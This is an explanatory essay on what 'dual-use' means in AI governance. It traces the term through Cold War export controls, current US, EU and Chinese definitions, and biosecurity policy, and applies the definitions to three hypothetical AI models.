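# What "dual-use" means in AI governance: civilian and military use, and use beyond intended purposes

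## The two meanings and where they came from

"Dual-use" describes goods, knowledge and technology that have more than one kind of use, usually with the suggestion that one of those uses is worrying. Export officials, biologists and arms-control researchers all use the term, and in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) it has two main meanings. The narrow sense covers things that have both civilian and military uses (including weapons of mass destruction). The broad sense covers anything people can use, usually to do harm, in ways its maker did not intend or foresee.

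An AI model can be dual-use in both senses for unrelated reasons. Suppose a company sells a model that finds flaws in software so that customers can repair them. An export official will call it dual-use because an army could use it to get into an enemy's networks. A safety researcher will call it dual-use because a criminal could use it to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The two may well think they agree, even though the official wants to know which foreign buyers get the model and the researcher wants to know what any user could do with it.

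*Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes criminals who used Claude, a model made by the US company Anthropic, to run parts of ransomware operations, including choosing which data to steal and how much ransom to demand. It also describes commercial drones made by DJI, which fighters have flown on a massive scale in Ukraine although DJI publicly opposes any combat use. The drones meet both definitions of dual-use, because fighters use a civilian product in a way its maker rejects. The ransomware case involves no army, so only the broad definition covers it.

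Writers disagree about which meaning is "narrow" and which is "broad". *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for disaster response, uses the narrow meaning for beneficial tools that later do harm, and the broad meaning for capabilities that move between humanitarian, police, border and military work, as when a flood-mapping system ends up supporting border surveillance. Boulanin and colleagues instead treat the civilian-and-military meaning as the narrower one, which fits the history better.

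### Nuclear energy and the Cold War

Most of the idea behind the narrow sense of "dual-use" is older than the term. In 1946, a US government committee looked for a way to put atomic energy under international control. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that the peaceful development of atomic energy and the development of bombs were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". A treaty that only outlawed the bomb would therefore leave each country relying on other countries' word. The committee concluded that inspection alone would fail as long as nations ran the dangerous stages themselves, because much of the activity being inspected would be the same whichever purpose it served. A single uranium diffusion plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors.

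The term is well documented in trade policy. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the informal body through which the United States and its allies agreed what not to sell to communist countries. It began work on 1 January 1950 and kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* is the chapter on CoCom in *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions. According to the chapter, the industrial list held the "dual-use items", which were nominally civilian but had military potential, such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

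Most of the arguments were about that industrial list. Hardly anyone disputed that the allies should withhold tanks and reactor fuel, but Western firms wanted to sell computers, and the buyers had many peaceful uses for them. CoCom could approve exceptions one sale at a time, and the value of the sales it approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. American firms generated about half of the requests, even though the US government had a reputation for wanting the strictest embargo. From early on, the label applied to goods for which governments had to weigh security against commerce.

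MIT MIx, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a different origin in *Defining "Dual-Use"*, where the term first referred to a set of nuclear materials after the Second World War. MIT MIx is right that the idea has nuclear origins, but the term probably did not first refer to nuclear materials. MIT MIx gives no source, and CoCom listed fissile material and reactors separately from its dual-use goods. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of countries that export nuclear technology, also keeps them separate, as it explains in its *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). In 1978 the group published guidelines for items especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. It added separate "dual-use" guidelines only in 1992, after evidence that one country had sought uncontrolled industrial equipment in order to build controlled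 items. The later guidelines cover items that also have non-nuclear uses, for instance in industry, so a machine tool can be dual-use, but a reactor falls under the earlier guidelines.

### Did the Office of Technology Assessment coin the term?

Boulanin and colleagues date the term even later. They write that the Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to point out that technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful purposes. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) repeats the claim in almost the same words.

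The claim is wrong, and the office's own publications refute it. Besides the passage on CoCom's lists, the 1979 report has a summary heading about whether anyone can determine the military risk in selling "a dual-use technology". The heading doesn't define the phrase, which suggests that members of Congress were expected to know it. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, used the term in the same way in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) and noted that dual-use items took up most of CoCom's attention. By 1987 the National Academies had a definition, "products or data with both commercial and military applications", in which the word "data" matters to anyone applying it to software. US export rules still use similar wording, "both commercial and military or proliferation applications", which the University of Washington's *Dual-Use* quotes.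 These sources don't settle who used the term first, but they show that it was in use by 1979.

In the 1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment broadened its use of the term "dual-use" within about a year. *Defense Conversion* (1993), a study of what to do with military laboratories after the Cold War, treated dual-use as a goal. The government could help American industry by redirecting research money from defence towards dual-use or civilian purposes. Seven months later, *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) used the term for a danger and described dual-use technologies or products as "those also having legitimate applications". *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) treated controls on dual-use goods as a useful tool that could hinder a weapons programme but not stop it.

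The word "legitimate" shifts the distinction away from civilian versus military use, because a country's army can have legitimate uses for a technology and a terrorist's laboratory is not military in any ordinary sense. This is a step towards the broad sense of "dual-use", though the office was still thinking about weapons. The office also noted that the feasibility of controlling a dual-use item depends on how extensive its other applications are, which is still true. A chemical with two industrial customers is easier to monitor than a technology that half the economy uses.

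"Dual-use" is still used as a term of approval as well as a warning. Reppy's *Managing Dual-Use Technology in an Age of Uncertainty* traces both senses to the Cold War, when the concept shaped both export controls and policies to bring more civilian technology into the armed forces. Investors now use the label for start-ups that sell to government and commercial customers, which MIT MIx finds confusing to founders and investors. When a company pitches its AI product to investors as "dual-use", it is using the term as a selling point.

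### From biology to AI

Concern about the life sciences came some two decades after concern about nuclear physics. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, date the first efforts to keep biology out of weapons to the late 1960s, and Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) date the concern about biotechnology to the 1970s. These dates do not show when biologists started using the term "dual-use".

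The narrow sense, civilian and military use, fit biology poorly because the danger there often comes from knowledge. A customs officer can stop a centrifuge, but a published method for making a virus more infectious is available across borders as soon as it appears, and someone who misuses it need not belong to an army. This led to the phrase "dual-use research of concern", for research whose results someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. Riebe and colleagues define dual-use in a similar way, as the capacity of a technology to serve good and intended purposes and also to cause harm through misuse, with no mention of military use. Export controls also moved partly in this direction. *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a later export-control agreement among states, restricts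 the communication of knowledge about listed items as well as the shipment of goods.

Both meanings carried over to AI. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) uses the narrow sense when it calls AI "the quintessential dual-use technology". It argues that railways spread everywhere but had little power to destroy, nuclear technology had that power but stayed mostly under government control, and AI combines wide diffusion with destructive potential. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) uses the broad sense. It discusses simulated populations built from language models, which could help officials test a policy before trying it on real people but could equally help someone work out how to manipulate those people.

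Boulanin and colleagues deliberately choose the broad sense because it covers political influence operations and criminal hacking, which a military definition would miss. They acknowledge the objection that machetes and cars are also open to violent misuse, and that ten years ago Toyota pick-up trucks were the terrorist organisation ISIS's vehicle of choice. They answer that AI lowers the skill needed for some sophisticated attacks, lets attackers work on a much larger scale and may introduce new ways of doing harm, such as the design of toxic molecules. That seems a fair answer, but these are all matters of degree, and pick-up trucks also make it easier to move fighters around. Anyone who writes the broad sense into law therefore has to say how much extra help to a wrongdoer is enough to count as dual-use, and most of the difficulty in the AI rules comes from setting that threshold.

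### How a foundation model works

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. It is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a computer gives the model a piece of data with something missing, such as the next word of a sentence, compares the model's prediction with the right answer, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the weights encode whatever the model can do. The developer need not have planned any of these skills, which makes it hard to apply a definition of dual-use based on what the developer intended.

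Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. For the most common designs there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of pieces of data)

For each word-piece in training, each parameter requires about two operations when the model makes a guess and about four more when the computer works out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 21 trillion word-pieces needs about 6 × (4×10^11) × (2.1×10^13), or roughly 5×10^25 operations. Lawmakers like this number because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But the amount of computation used in training is only loosely connected with how dangerous the model is.

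The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model. If the developer keeps the weights closed, people use the model through a website or a paid connection, and the developer can watch for abuse, refuse requests and block users. If the weights are open, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot take them back. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data. Fine-tuning can add a skill or stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and it usually costs a tiny fraction of the original training, so outsiders can adapt a model to purposes its developer never intended.

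The abbreviation CBRN, which recurs in the rules, stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. CBRN means roughly the same as the older phrase "weapons of mass destruction".

### Three test models

Definitions are easier to compare when applied to the same cases. The three models below are hypothetical, and their sizes fall on different sides of the thresholds in actual laws.

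The protein model is small, with 2 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on biological sequences, using 5×10^23 operations. It designs proteins. Many medicines and some of the most potent toxins are proteins.

The general model has 400 billion parameters and took 5×10^25 operations to train, a hundred times as many as the protein model. It writes text and code, answers questions, and is strong at finding software flaws. Its developer keeps the weights closed and has added safeguards that make it refuse some requests.

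The image model has 30 billion parameters and was trained with 10^24 operations. It takes images and text as input, its weights are open, and it gives no help with weapons of mass destruction. An army has downloaded and fine-tuned it to identify targets.

Sorting these three has legal consequences, because the definition in a statute determines which developers must report what they are building, which must test a model before release and which need a licence before a foreign customer may have it. In 2023, Executive Order 14110 made "dual-use foundation model" a separate legal category in the US. If the wording is vague, cautious firms report everything and swamp the officials who read the reports, while others assume the rule doesn't apply to them. Even a clear definition can cover models that nobody had in mind. A rule about military use covers the image model, because an army is already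 using it to find targets. A rule about help with CBRN weapons does not cover that model but may cover the protein model, which has a fifteenth of the parameters and perhaps no military customer.

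## Civilian and military use: the export-control definition

Export-control rules contain the most exact definition of the narrow sense of "dual-use", because officials have to enforce it at a border. An export control requires a government licence to transfer listed goods, software or technology to foreign places or persons. "Technology" in these rules means the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so the drawings for a machine may need a licence as well as the machine itself.

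### Four definitions

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports of dual-use goods, explains the term "dual use" in section 730.3 of the Export Administration Regulations, *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*. The EU's definition is in Article 2 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021), and China's appears in Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026). A fourth definition, which has no legal force, comes from a glossary that the Brookings Institution (2024) published for an unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University in Beijing on AI and national security. American experts compiled the glossary and Chinese experts wrote a parallel one, so that each side would know what the other meant.

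| Source | Core of the definition | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Items with civil as well as military applications | Applications in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction |
| European Union | Items, including software and technology, usable for civil and military purposes | Items usable to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to deliver them |
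| Xinhua, on Chinese law | Goods, technologies or services usable for civil or military purposes | Anything that could increase "military potential", especially through weapons of mass destruction |
| Brookings Institution | Goods or technologies usable for civil and military applications | Use in developing and producing military systems |

The American regulation also includes terrorism, which extends the term beyond military use. This wording dates from 2013. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Export Administration Regulations* (2001) did not mention terrorism and contrasted civil uses only with "military and other strategic uses (e.g., nuclear)". The export-control statute, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, adds law-enforcement-related applications. Another American law, on defence procurement, again treats dual use as a selling point. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* for that field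 does not mention danger and defines a dual-use product as one "capable of meeting requirements for military and nonmilitary applications".

The European definition has a wide clause on weapons of mass destruction, though it doesn't mention terrorism. The clause covers any item that people can use to design a biological weapon, whether or not the item also has a civilian use. The regulation also adds a human-rights rule to this military definition. The rule applies to cyber-surveillance items, which are dual-use items "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons" through data from information and telecommunication systems. A government can require a licence to export one of these, even an unlisted one, if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. The likely user is a police force or an intelligence service targeting people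 in its own country.

The Brookings entry mentions neither terrorism nor weapons of mass destruction, though US export law includes both in its definition of "dual-use." A Chinese official who relied on the entry to learn what Americans mean by the term would miss these parts of the definition. The entry's only footnote cites a US State Department page about the EU's control lists.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, has no definition of "dual-use". Its founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), uses the term throughout without explaining it. Members instead choose which items to control using criteria reprinted in a compendium of the group's guidelines (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2018). The items should be "major or key elements" for developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members also consider whether countries outside the group supply the item,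 whether they can control its export effectively, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another regime already covers it. They can therefore leave an item with obvious military uses off the list if nobody could stop its sale.

The test in these texts is what people can do with an item, and none of them mentions the maker's intentions. Two firms that sell the same sensor therefore get the same classification, even if one opposes military use and the other seeks military customers. Design does matter in some cases, such as surveillance tools "specially designed" for covert use, but an official can usually find evidence of design in the product itself.

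### From definition to licence

Meeting the definition doesn't by itself create any obligation. A Dutch firm that wanted to sell a laser sensor to a research institute abroad, for example, would first check whether the sensor is on the EU's control list, Annex I to the regulation. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) implements what governments have agreed in international groups: the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and related goods, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological items, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The list has ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, and the American list has much the same ten.

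An entry usually names a kind of product and then gives technical parameters, such as an accuracy or a speed. If the Dutch sensor falls short of them, it is not on the list. Changing a number can therefore matter as much as changing a definition. In December 2002, for example, Wassenaar members lowered the standard displacement above which they report warship deliveries to one another from 750 tonnes to 150, which brought in many smaller vessels. Governments also add entries as technology changes. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the September 2026 update to the EU list added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing circuits.

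If the sensor is on the list, exporting it is still allowed, but the firm needs an authorisation. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary, describes five types of authorisation. Some are general and let any exporter who meets the conditions ship certain items to ten friendly countries, including Japan and the United States, without a separate decision on each sale. Others cover one exporter and one buyer for up to two years, and the firm must tell officials who will use the sensor and for what.

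An unlisted sensor can still need a licence under a catch-all control, which depends on the user or the buyer's intended use rather than the item's specifications. Article 4 of the EU regulation applies if the sensor is intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military equipment. An exporter that knows of such a plan must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Member states may also require one when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

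The authorities can also start the process themselves by telling an exporter that a particular sale needs a licence. In the United States, they do this with an "is informed" letter. This is quick because officials do not have to amend a regulation or persuade forty other governments first, but a competitor who has not received a letter may go on selling the same thing to the same customer.

Some controls name the user. According to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025), a bulletin on trade controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security added 26 organisations and three addresses to its Entity List on 9 October 2025, most of them in China. In July 2026 China barred exports of dual-use items to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Xinhua reported that a Chinese spokesperson described this as a response to EU sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong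 Kong. In November the EU tightened its rules for 15 Russian organisations and took another off its list after that organisation gave assurances about its trade with Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). In each case the government's view of the customer changed while the goods stayed the same, and China's decision had a good deal to do with its dispute with the EU.

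The U.S. Code treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Bureau of Export Administration explained in 2001 that a demonstration or a spoken briefing is enough, so an engineer in Ohio may need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign colleague in the same office. The EU's nearest equivalent is narrower. It covers technical help to visitors from outside the EU, and only if the authorities have told the helper, or the helper already knows, that the listed item involved may be meant for one of the weapons-related uses in Article 4.

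Finally, export controls have exclusions for what is already public. *Double-edged tech*, a brief by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, notes that Wassenaar and the EU exclude software "generally available to the public". The EU's rules on technical assistance exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research, and American rules make a similar exception for published material. These exclusions are sensible, since a licence cannot restrict access to what everyone already has. But a developer who posts a program online for anyone to download may face fewer export formalities than one who sells it to a few customers.

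### Telling civilian from military use

Export law settles whether an item could serve an army. It doesn't settle how easily an outsider can find out whether an army is using it, and that depends heavily on the technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a theory of this in 2023, which Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, summarises and applies to foundation models. (Alan Hickey wrote the paper at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.)

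Vaynman and Volpe describe a dual-use technology by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily other states can tell its civilian uses from its military ones. Integration is how widely and deeply the technology is built into both the civilian economy and the armed forces. Space and cyber technology have low distinguishability, and drones have high integration.

The theory is about arms control, where each side must let the other check on it. When distinguishability is low, an inspector needs a lot of information to be sure that a facility is civilian. When integration is high, that information is more likely to expose a military weakness. A technology with both problems is the hardest to monitor, because the inspector has to see more and the host can safely show less. The inspectors that the Acheson-Lilienthal committee imagined inside a uranium plant would have had trouble with distinguishability,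 but integration was less of a problem because uranium plants aren't part of ordinary workplaces such as offices and hospitals.

Hickey argues that foundation models tend to have both problems, though not equally at every stage. Among the inputs, distinguishability is low for data, very low for algorithms and low to medium for computing power, since the same data centre can run climate models or war simulations. In the finished model, distinguishability falls further as the model becomes more general. It rises once someone builds the model into a system, at least where weapons hardware is involved, because a missile launcher has few civilian uses. After deployment, it depends on whether armies and businesses use similar models and how much civilian progress carries over to military use.

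Hickey uses Aegis, an American missile-defence system, to show how generality can remove reassurance. Aegis works against short- and medium-range missiles but would do badly against longer-range ones. By Hickey's account, the United States could therefore propose it for the Black Sea in 2009 as a defence against Iran, and Russia could accept that it wasn't the target. A model that can track medium-range missiles and then generalise to longer ranges doesn't offer that reassurance. But the launcher and its interceptors would still have limits that Russia could observe, so less reassurance would be lost than the software alone suggests.

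The cost of converting a civilian model to military use is central to the argument. If conversion is expensive and slow, other states have time to notice it, and a civilian model can pass for what it is. Hickey counts research for the particular military task, joining the model to military hardware, testing it, and making it work with existing defence systems. The training itself can be very cheap. Take the image model, with 30 billion parameters and 10^24 operations of original training, and suppose the army fine-tunes it on 100 million pieces of data. By the rule of thumb from the first section:

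6 × (3×10^10) × 10^8 ≈ 1.8×10^19 operations

That is about 1/55,000 of the original training. An army that skips most of the testing can convert the model for little more than the cost of collecting the pictures. Most of the expense and delay comes from careful testing and from connecting the model to weapons.

Hickey also suggests measuring the spillover as a ratio. If civilian capabilities improve by x per cent and military capabilities then improve by y per cent, the ratio is y/x. For example, a 20 per cent civilian gain that produced a 2 per cent military gain would give a ratio of 0.1. A ratio close to 1 means that civilian and military capabilities are hard to tell apart. Hickey judged the ratio low in mid-2024 because models were not reliable enough for many military settings and armies had barely adopted them. Hickey expected it to rise as those barriers fell.

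The ratio is useful as an illustration but probably not as a measurement. Military capability has no unit, and a low ratio could mean that conversion is hard or just that a defence ministry buys slowly. Conversion cost is the better of the two ideas because it indicates how much it would take to convert a technology to military use, while the legal definitions establish only that such a use is possible.

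### Drones and pick-up trucks

Boulanin and colleagues point out that AI features in civilian drones can steer the aircraft and identify and follow people and objects. These features are useful to both wedding photographers and artillery spotters. The DJI drones from the first section are therefore dual-use under every definition in the table, whatever DJI says about their use in combat. They need almost no conversion for reconnaissance, since a soldier only has to switch the drone on.

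The Wassenaar Arrangement counts a drone as military, for the purpose of reporting deliveries, if it is "specially designed, modified, or equipped for military use". An unmodified consumer drone does not meet this definition, but one that a soldier has fitted with a grenade release fits it well. The same drone can therefore change category after export, when customs officers can no longer inspect it.

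The EU's catch-all also has a gap. Article 4 defines "military end-use" as building an item into listed military equipment, or using certain equipment or unfinished products to make such equipment. This does not cover a soldier flying an ordinary drone to look over a hill. The Wassenaar Arrangement's guidance, though members can choose their own wording, would cover more. It includes use "in conjunction with" an item on a military list, and a drone that directs artillery fire seems to qualify.

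The Toyota pick-ups that ISIS favoured also meet the definition, since they have civil applications and the American version mentions terrorism. But an ordinary pick-up fails nearly every test for a place on a control list. It is hardly a key element of military capability, and buyers can find one almost anywhere. Even a truck with a heavy machine gun in the back falls outside Wassenaar's reporting category for armoured combat vehicles, because the category requires armour even if the gun meets the minimum calibre of 12.5 millimetres. Exporters can keep selling pick-ups to farmers, which fits Wassenaar's promise not to impede "bona fide civil transactions". But the controls do little to stop another group like ISIS from buying a fleet of them unless officials know who the buyer is.

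### The three test models

All three test models are dual-use in the narrow sense, for different reasons.

The protein model qualifies as dual-use under both the American and the European definitions because it can design toxins, which brings it under their wording on weapons of mass destruction. Neither definition requires military interest in the model or depends on how much the model helps. The EU wording includes "design", so the model qualifies even though a toxin design is still far from a weapon. The Brookings entry fits the model less well, because a poisoner working alone is not developing a military system.

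The general model qualifies as dual-use because an army could use its skill at finding software flaws. But what an item can be used for depends on who has it and in what form, so a test has to specify both. If the developer keeps the weights closed and the model reliably refuses to help with an attack, customers can't use all of its capabilities. If the weights leak, anyone who obtains them can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning.

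The image model has the most certain military use, since an army already uses it, but it is also the model export officials can do least about. It could help police pick out demonstrators, but the EU's rule on cyber-surveillance would not cover it because it was not specially designed for covert surveillance. Its weights are open, so the exclusion for generally available software may well keep it off the control lists too.

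### The objection that everything qualifies

If pick-up trucks and image models are dual-use, the term may exclude very little, since armies also use spreadsheets, boots and weather forecasts. The problem is worse with foundation models, which developers want to be useful for as many things as possible. Hickey writes that sorting the capabilities of increasingly general models into military and civilian is very difficult even in principle. Strategic awareness and long-term planning help both a general and the manager of a supermarket chain.

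Export officials have a good reply to the complaint that the definition covers trucks. They rely on the lists and parameters, not the definition, to narrow what is controlled, and most trucks cross most borders without trouble. American export controls also extend beyond the definition. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Export Administration Regulations cover purely civilian items as well, and some exclusively military ones that don't warrant the stricter rules for arms. The 2001 edition called "dual use" a "convenient term" and a "short-hand".

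That reply works for goods with a measurable property that tracks their military value. If more accurate machine tools make better centrifuges, a government can set a limit on accuracy, and factories that need less precision can buy freely. The reply is much weaker for foundation models, which fit Wassenaar's own criteria poorly. Members want a clear and objective specification, and the obvious measure is training compute. But the protein model, which has the most direct link to weapons of mass destruction, used the least compute of the three test models, so a limit low enough to cover it would also cover the other two. A limit based on measured abilities would track military value more closely, but fine-tuning can change those abilities after the sale. Members also want to be able to control the export, which is hard when the export is a file that can be copied. Foreign availability is another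 criterion, and it counts against listing a model if developers outside the group publish a comparable one.

A 2024 CFG brief raised similar doubts, arguing that dual-use frameworks try to identify specific uses of a technology, while even testing for everything a general-purpose model can do is hard. At that time, the main multilateral lists didn't explicitly name advanced AI models, although several covered software for weapons development. Governments have found it easier to write parameters for chips, but even there they have begun to consider more than the hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) introduced a rule in November that depends partly on who uses the computing power from abroad.

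Catch-all controls avoid the problem of parameters because they depend on the buyer and the use. They could work tolerably well for a closed model with paying customers, at least where the developer checks who the customers are. They work badly for open weights. The army downloaded the image model's file, so the developer had no sale to report and no buyer to suspect.

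## Harmful use that the maker did not intend

Export officials look at what people can do with an item, regardless of what its maker intended. Under the broad definition of "dual-use", the maker's intent also matters, so two programs with identical code can get different labels if one firm wrote its program to test the security of hospital networks and another wrote it to extort money from hospitals.

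Forge (2009), in *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, starts from the general idea that a technology is dual-use if its primary purpose is good, or at least not bad, it has a secondary use that is bad, and its developers did not intend the bad use. Forge was answering the bioethicist David Resnik, who wanted a definition narrow enough to keep control manageable but wide enough to include everything of real concern. Forge's final definition covers only weapons. The general idea is closer to what people in AI usually mean by the term, though each of its three conditions is hard to apply in some cases.

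### A good or neutral purpose

A program whose only function is to lock other people's computers until they pay is not dual-use, because it has no good purpose. Forge reaches the same conclusion about nerve gases, which must be kept secure but have no good use. The label is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous something is. A law that covered only dual-use software, in this sense, would miss the programs that criminals write for themselves, so legislators would need to ban those separately.

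Most attack tools are harder to classify. Security firms write programs that break into a customer's network, with the customer's permission, to find weak points before a criminal does. Such a program may be identical to one written by a criminal, so an official who has only the code cannot tell what its author intended.

Calling a purpose good or bad also depends on one's values. Forge counts all weapons development as bad, even to defend a friendly state, and admits to assuming this without argument. On that view, a missile-guidance program is not dual-use, because its primary purpose is bad. Satellite navigation, which armed forces built for themselves and drivers now use, would be what Forge calls "reverse dual use", where the good use came second. Forge sets such cases aside. To an export official, however, a navigation receiver with both military and civilian customers is an ordinary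 dual-use item.

### A harmful secondary use

People can do harm with a tool without meaning to. Suppose a hospital clerk asks a chatbot for the dose of a drug, copies down a wrong answer, and a patient dies. Writers on dual use disagree about whether the term covers accidental harm like this.

UK Parliament's *The Dual-Use Dilemma* (2009), a briefing note for members, defines misuse as "any unethical intended use of science", which excludes unintended harm. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) also excludes unintended harms, such as gender stereotypes reproduced by translation software. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) includes "malevolent or negligent use", provided the harm is on a large scale. At the other extreme, Dirk Hovy and Shannon Spruit defined dual use in 2016 as "unintended consequences of research".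 Kaffee and colleagues object that this leaves out malicious reuse.

A practical reason to keep negligence separate from deliberate misuse is that the remedies can conflict. A more accurate chatbot protects the clerk's patients, but it is also more useful to a poisoner. In a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, by contrast, a careless technician and a thief could release the same virus. Many of the same precautions work against both, so one set of rules for accidents and attacks makes more sense there.

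### A harm the developer expected

A maker can expect a harm without intending it. A firm that sells voice-cloning software to film studios may know that some customers will use it to impersonate people's relatives on the phone. The firm doesn't intend this, so the software is dual-use by Forge's wording.

If the condition were instead that the maker had not foreseen the harm, the software would stop being dual-use once someone at the firm predicted its use in telephone fraud. The firms that studied misuse most carefully would then have the fewest dual-use products. A definition that mentions uses the maker did not "intend or foresee" should therefore require only that the maker did not intend them. Whether the maker foresaw the harm matters more for deciding who is to blame, and EU law has made foreseeability a legal test.

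Intention is also hard to establish for a foundation model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that developers do not design generative models for a specific purpose, so it is hard to say what the benefits are, let alone which uses are secondary. A model may also have several makers. For example, one company might train a model to answer questions, and a second might fine-tune it to write fake bank letters. The original model is still dual-use because its developer did not intend the fraud, but the fine-tuned version is not, because it was made for fraud.

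### Forge's own definition

Forge thinks the mere possibility of a bad use is too weak a test, and uses likelihood instead. Knowledge or technology is dual-use if there is a high enough risk that people will use it to design or produce a weapon. An object is dual-use if there is a great enough threat that someone will put it in an improvised weapon. Neither definition covers things whose primary purpose is weapons development. Forge says a threat exists only if a group intends the harm, and its level depends on how likely the group is to succeed.

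Whether something counts as dual-use depends on the time and place. Farmers buy ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, but bomb-makers buy it too, so Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply. A country where nobody made bombs from it would have no reason to call it dual-use. Forge observes that even scissors are dual-use in the area between an airport's security check and its baggage hall.

The definition fits much of the AI debate badly because it leaves out fraud, blackmail and political manipulation, none of which needs a weapon. Forge also sees no point in classifying objects as dual-use when they are so widely available that no government could control their supply. This confuses whether a thing is dangerous with whether a government can control it, and Forge concedes that it is unclear how hard a government must try before it can call something uncontrollable. By the same reasoning,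 the image model would stop being dual-use once enough people had downloaded it, even though the army would still be using it to find targets.

### Dual-use research of concern

Biologists have the most experience turning the broad sense of "dual-use" into rules. In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink. Both meanings of "dual-use" seem to come from this report. Forge quotes a passage from it about civilian technologies with military uses. Grinbaum and Adomaitis quote its definition of worrying research as research that could "reasonably lead to knowledge, products or technologies that could be directly diverted", or that could threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

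In this definition, "reasonably" rules out far-fetched chains of events, and "directly" rules out findings that no one could misuse without years of further work. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, adopted the definition in 2007. The board also listed seven kinds of result that make research a concern. The table shows them beside the counterparts that Grinbaum and Adomaitis propose for language models.

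| The board's category: research that... | Counterpart for language models |
|---|---|
| makes a biological agent or toxin more harmful | Persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and stronger cyberattacks |
| disrupts immunity or a vaccine without clinical or agricultural justification | Output that defeats fact-checking and other ways of verifying content |
| makes an agent resist treatment or evade detection | Unpredictable or undetectable behaviour without robust controls |
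| makes an agent more stable or easier to spread | Disguised malicious code, and text that appears faster than people can check it |
| changes which hosts an agent can infect | Lower costs, which let more people carry out attacks |
| makes a host population more susceptible | Society's growing dependence on AI-generated content |
| creates a new agent or toxin, or revives an extinct one | New kinds of harm, and automated phishing and malicious code |

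The best-known dispute over such research concerned H5N1, a bird influenza virus. In 2012 two teams published work in which they altered the virus so that it could spread through the air among mammals. They wanted to know which genetic features would let it cause a pandemic, and argued that this knowledge was essential for protecting public health. Critics replied that the teams had created a new virus that could cause a pandemic. According to Grinbaum and Adomaitis, restrictions on publication lasted only a few months and ended once the researchers revised their article. A freeze on federal funding lasted until 2017, when the US health department published a framework for deciding which projects to support.

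The H5N1 teams intended to produce a dangerous property, but they did not intend anyone to do harm with it. Their work still counts as dual-use research because Forge's condition is about the harmful use. The same is true of the work of a developer who trains a model to find software flaws so that customers can repair them.

An earlier case shows that a stated purpose proves little. In 2005, scientists published a reconstruction of the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic. They wrote that "historical curiosity" had driven the work, and in a late revision of the paper they added that the work's fundamental purpose was to protect public health. They may well have believed both, but an official who relied on stated purposes would have classified the research differently depending on the draft.

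### US policy after 2025

In May 2025 President Trump directed federal agencies by executive order to suspend funding for research that might make pathogens more dangerous. The Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research of 20 July 2026 (United States Government, 2026) replaces the 2024 policy on dual-use research of concern. The new policy uses the phrase "dual use" only in the titles of the old policies. Its term is "dangerous gain-of-function research", which federal agencies may not fund at all.

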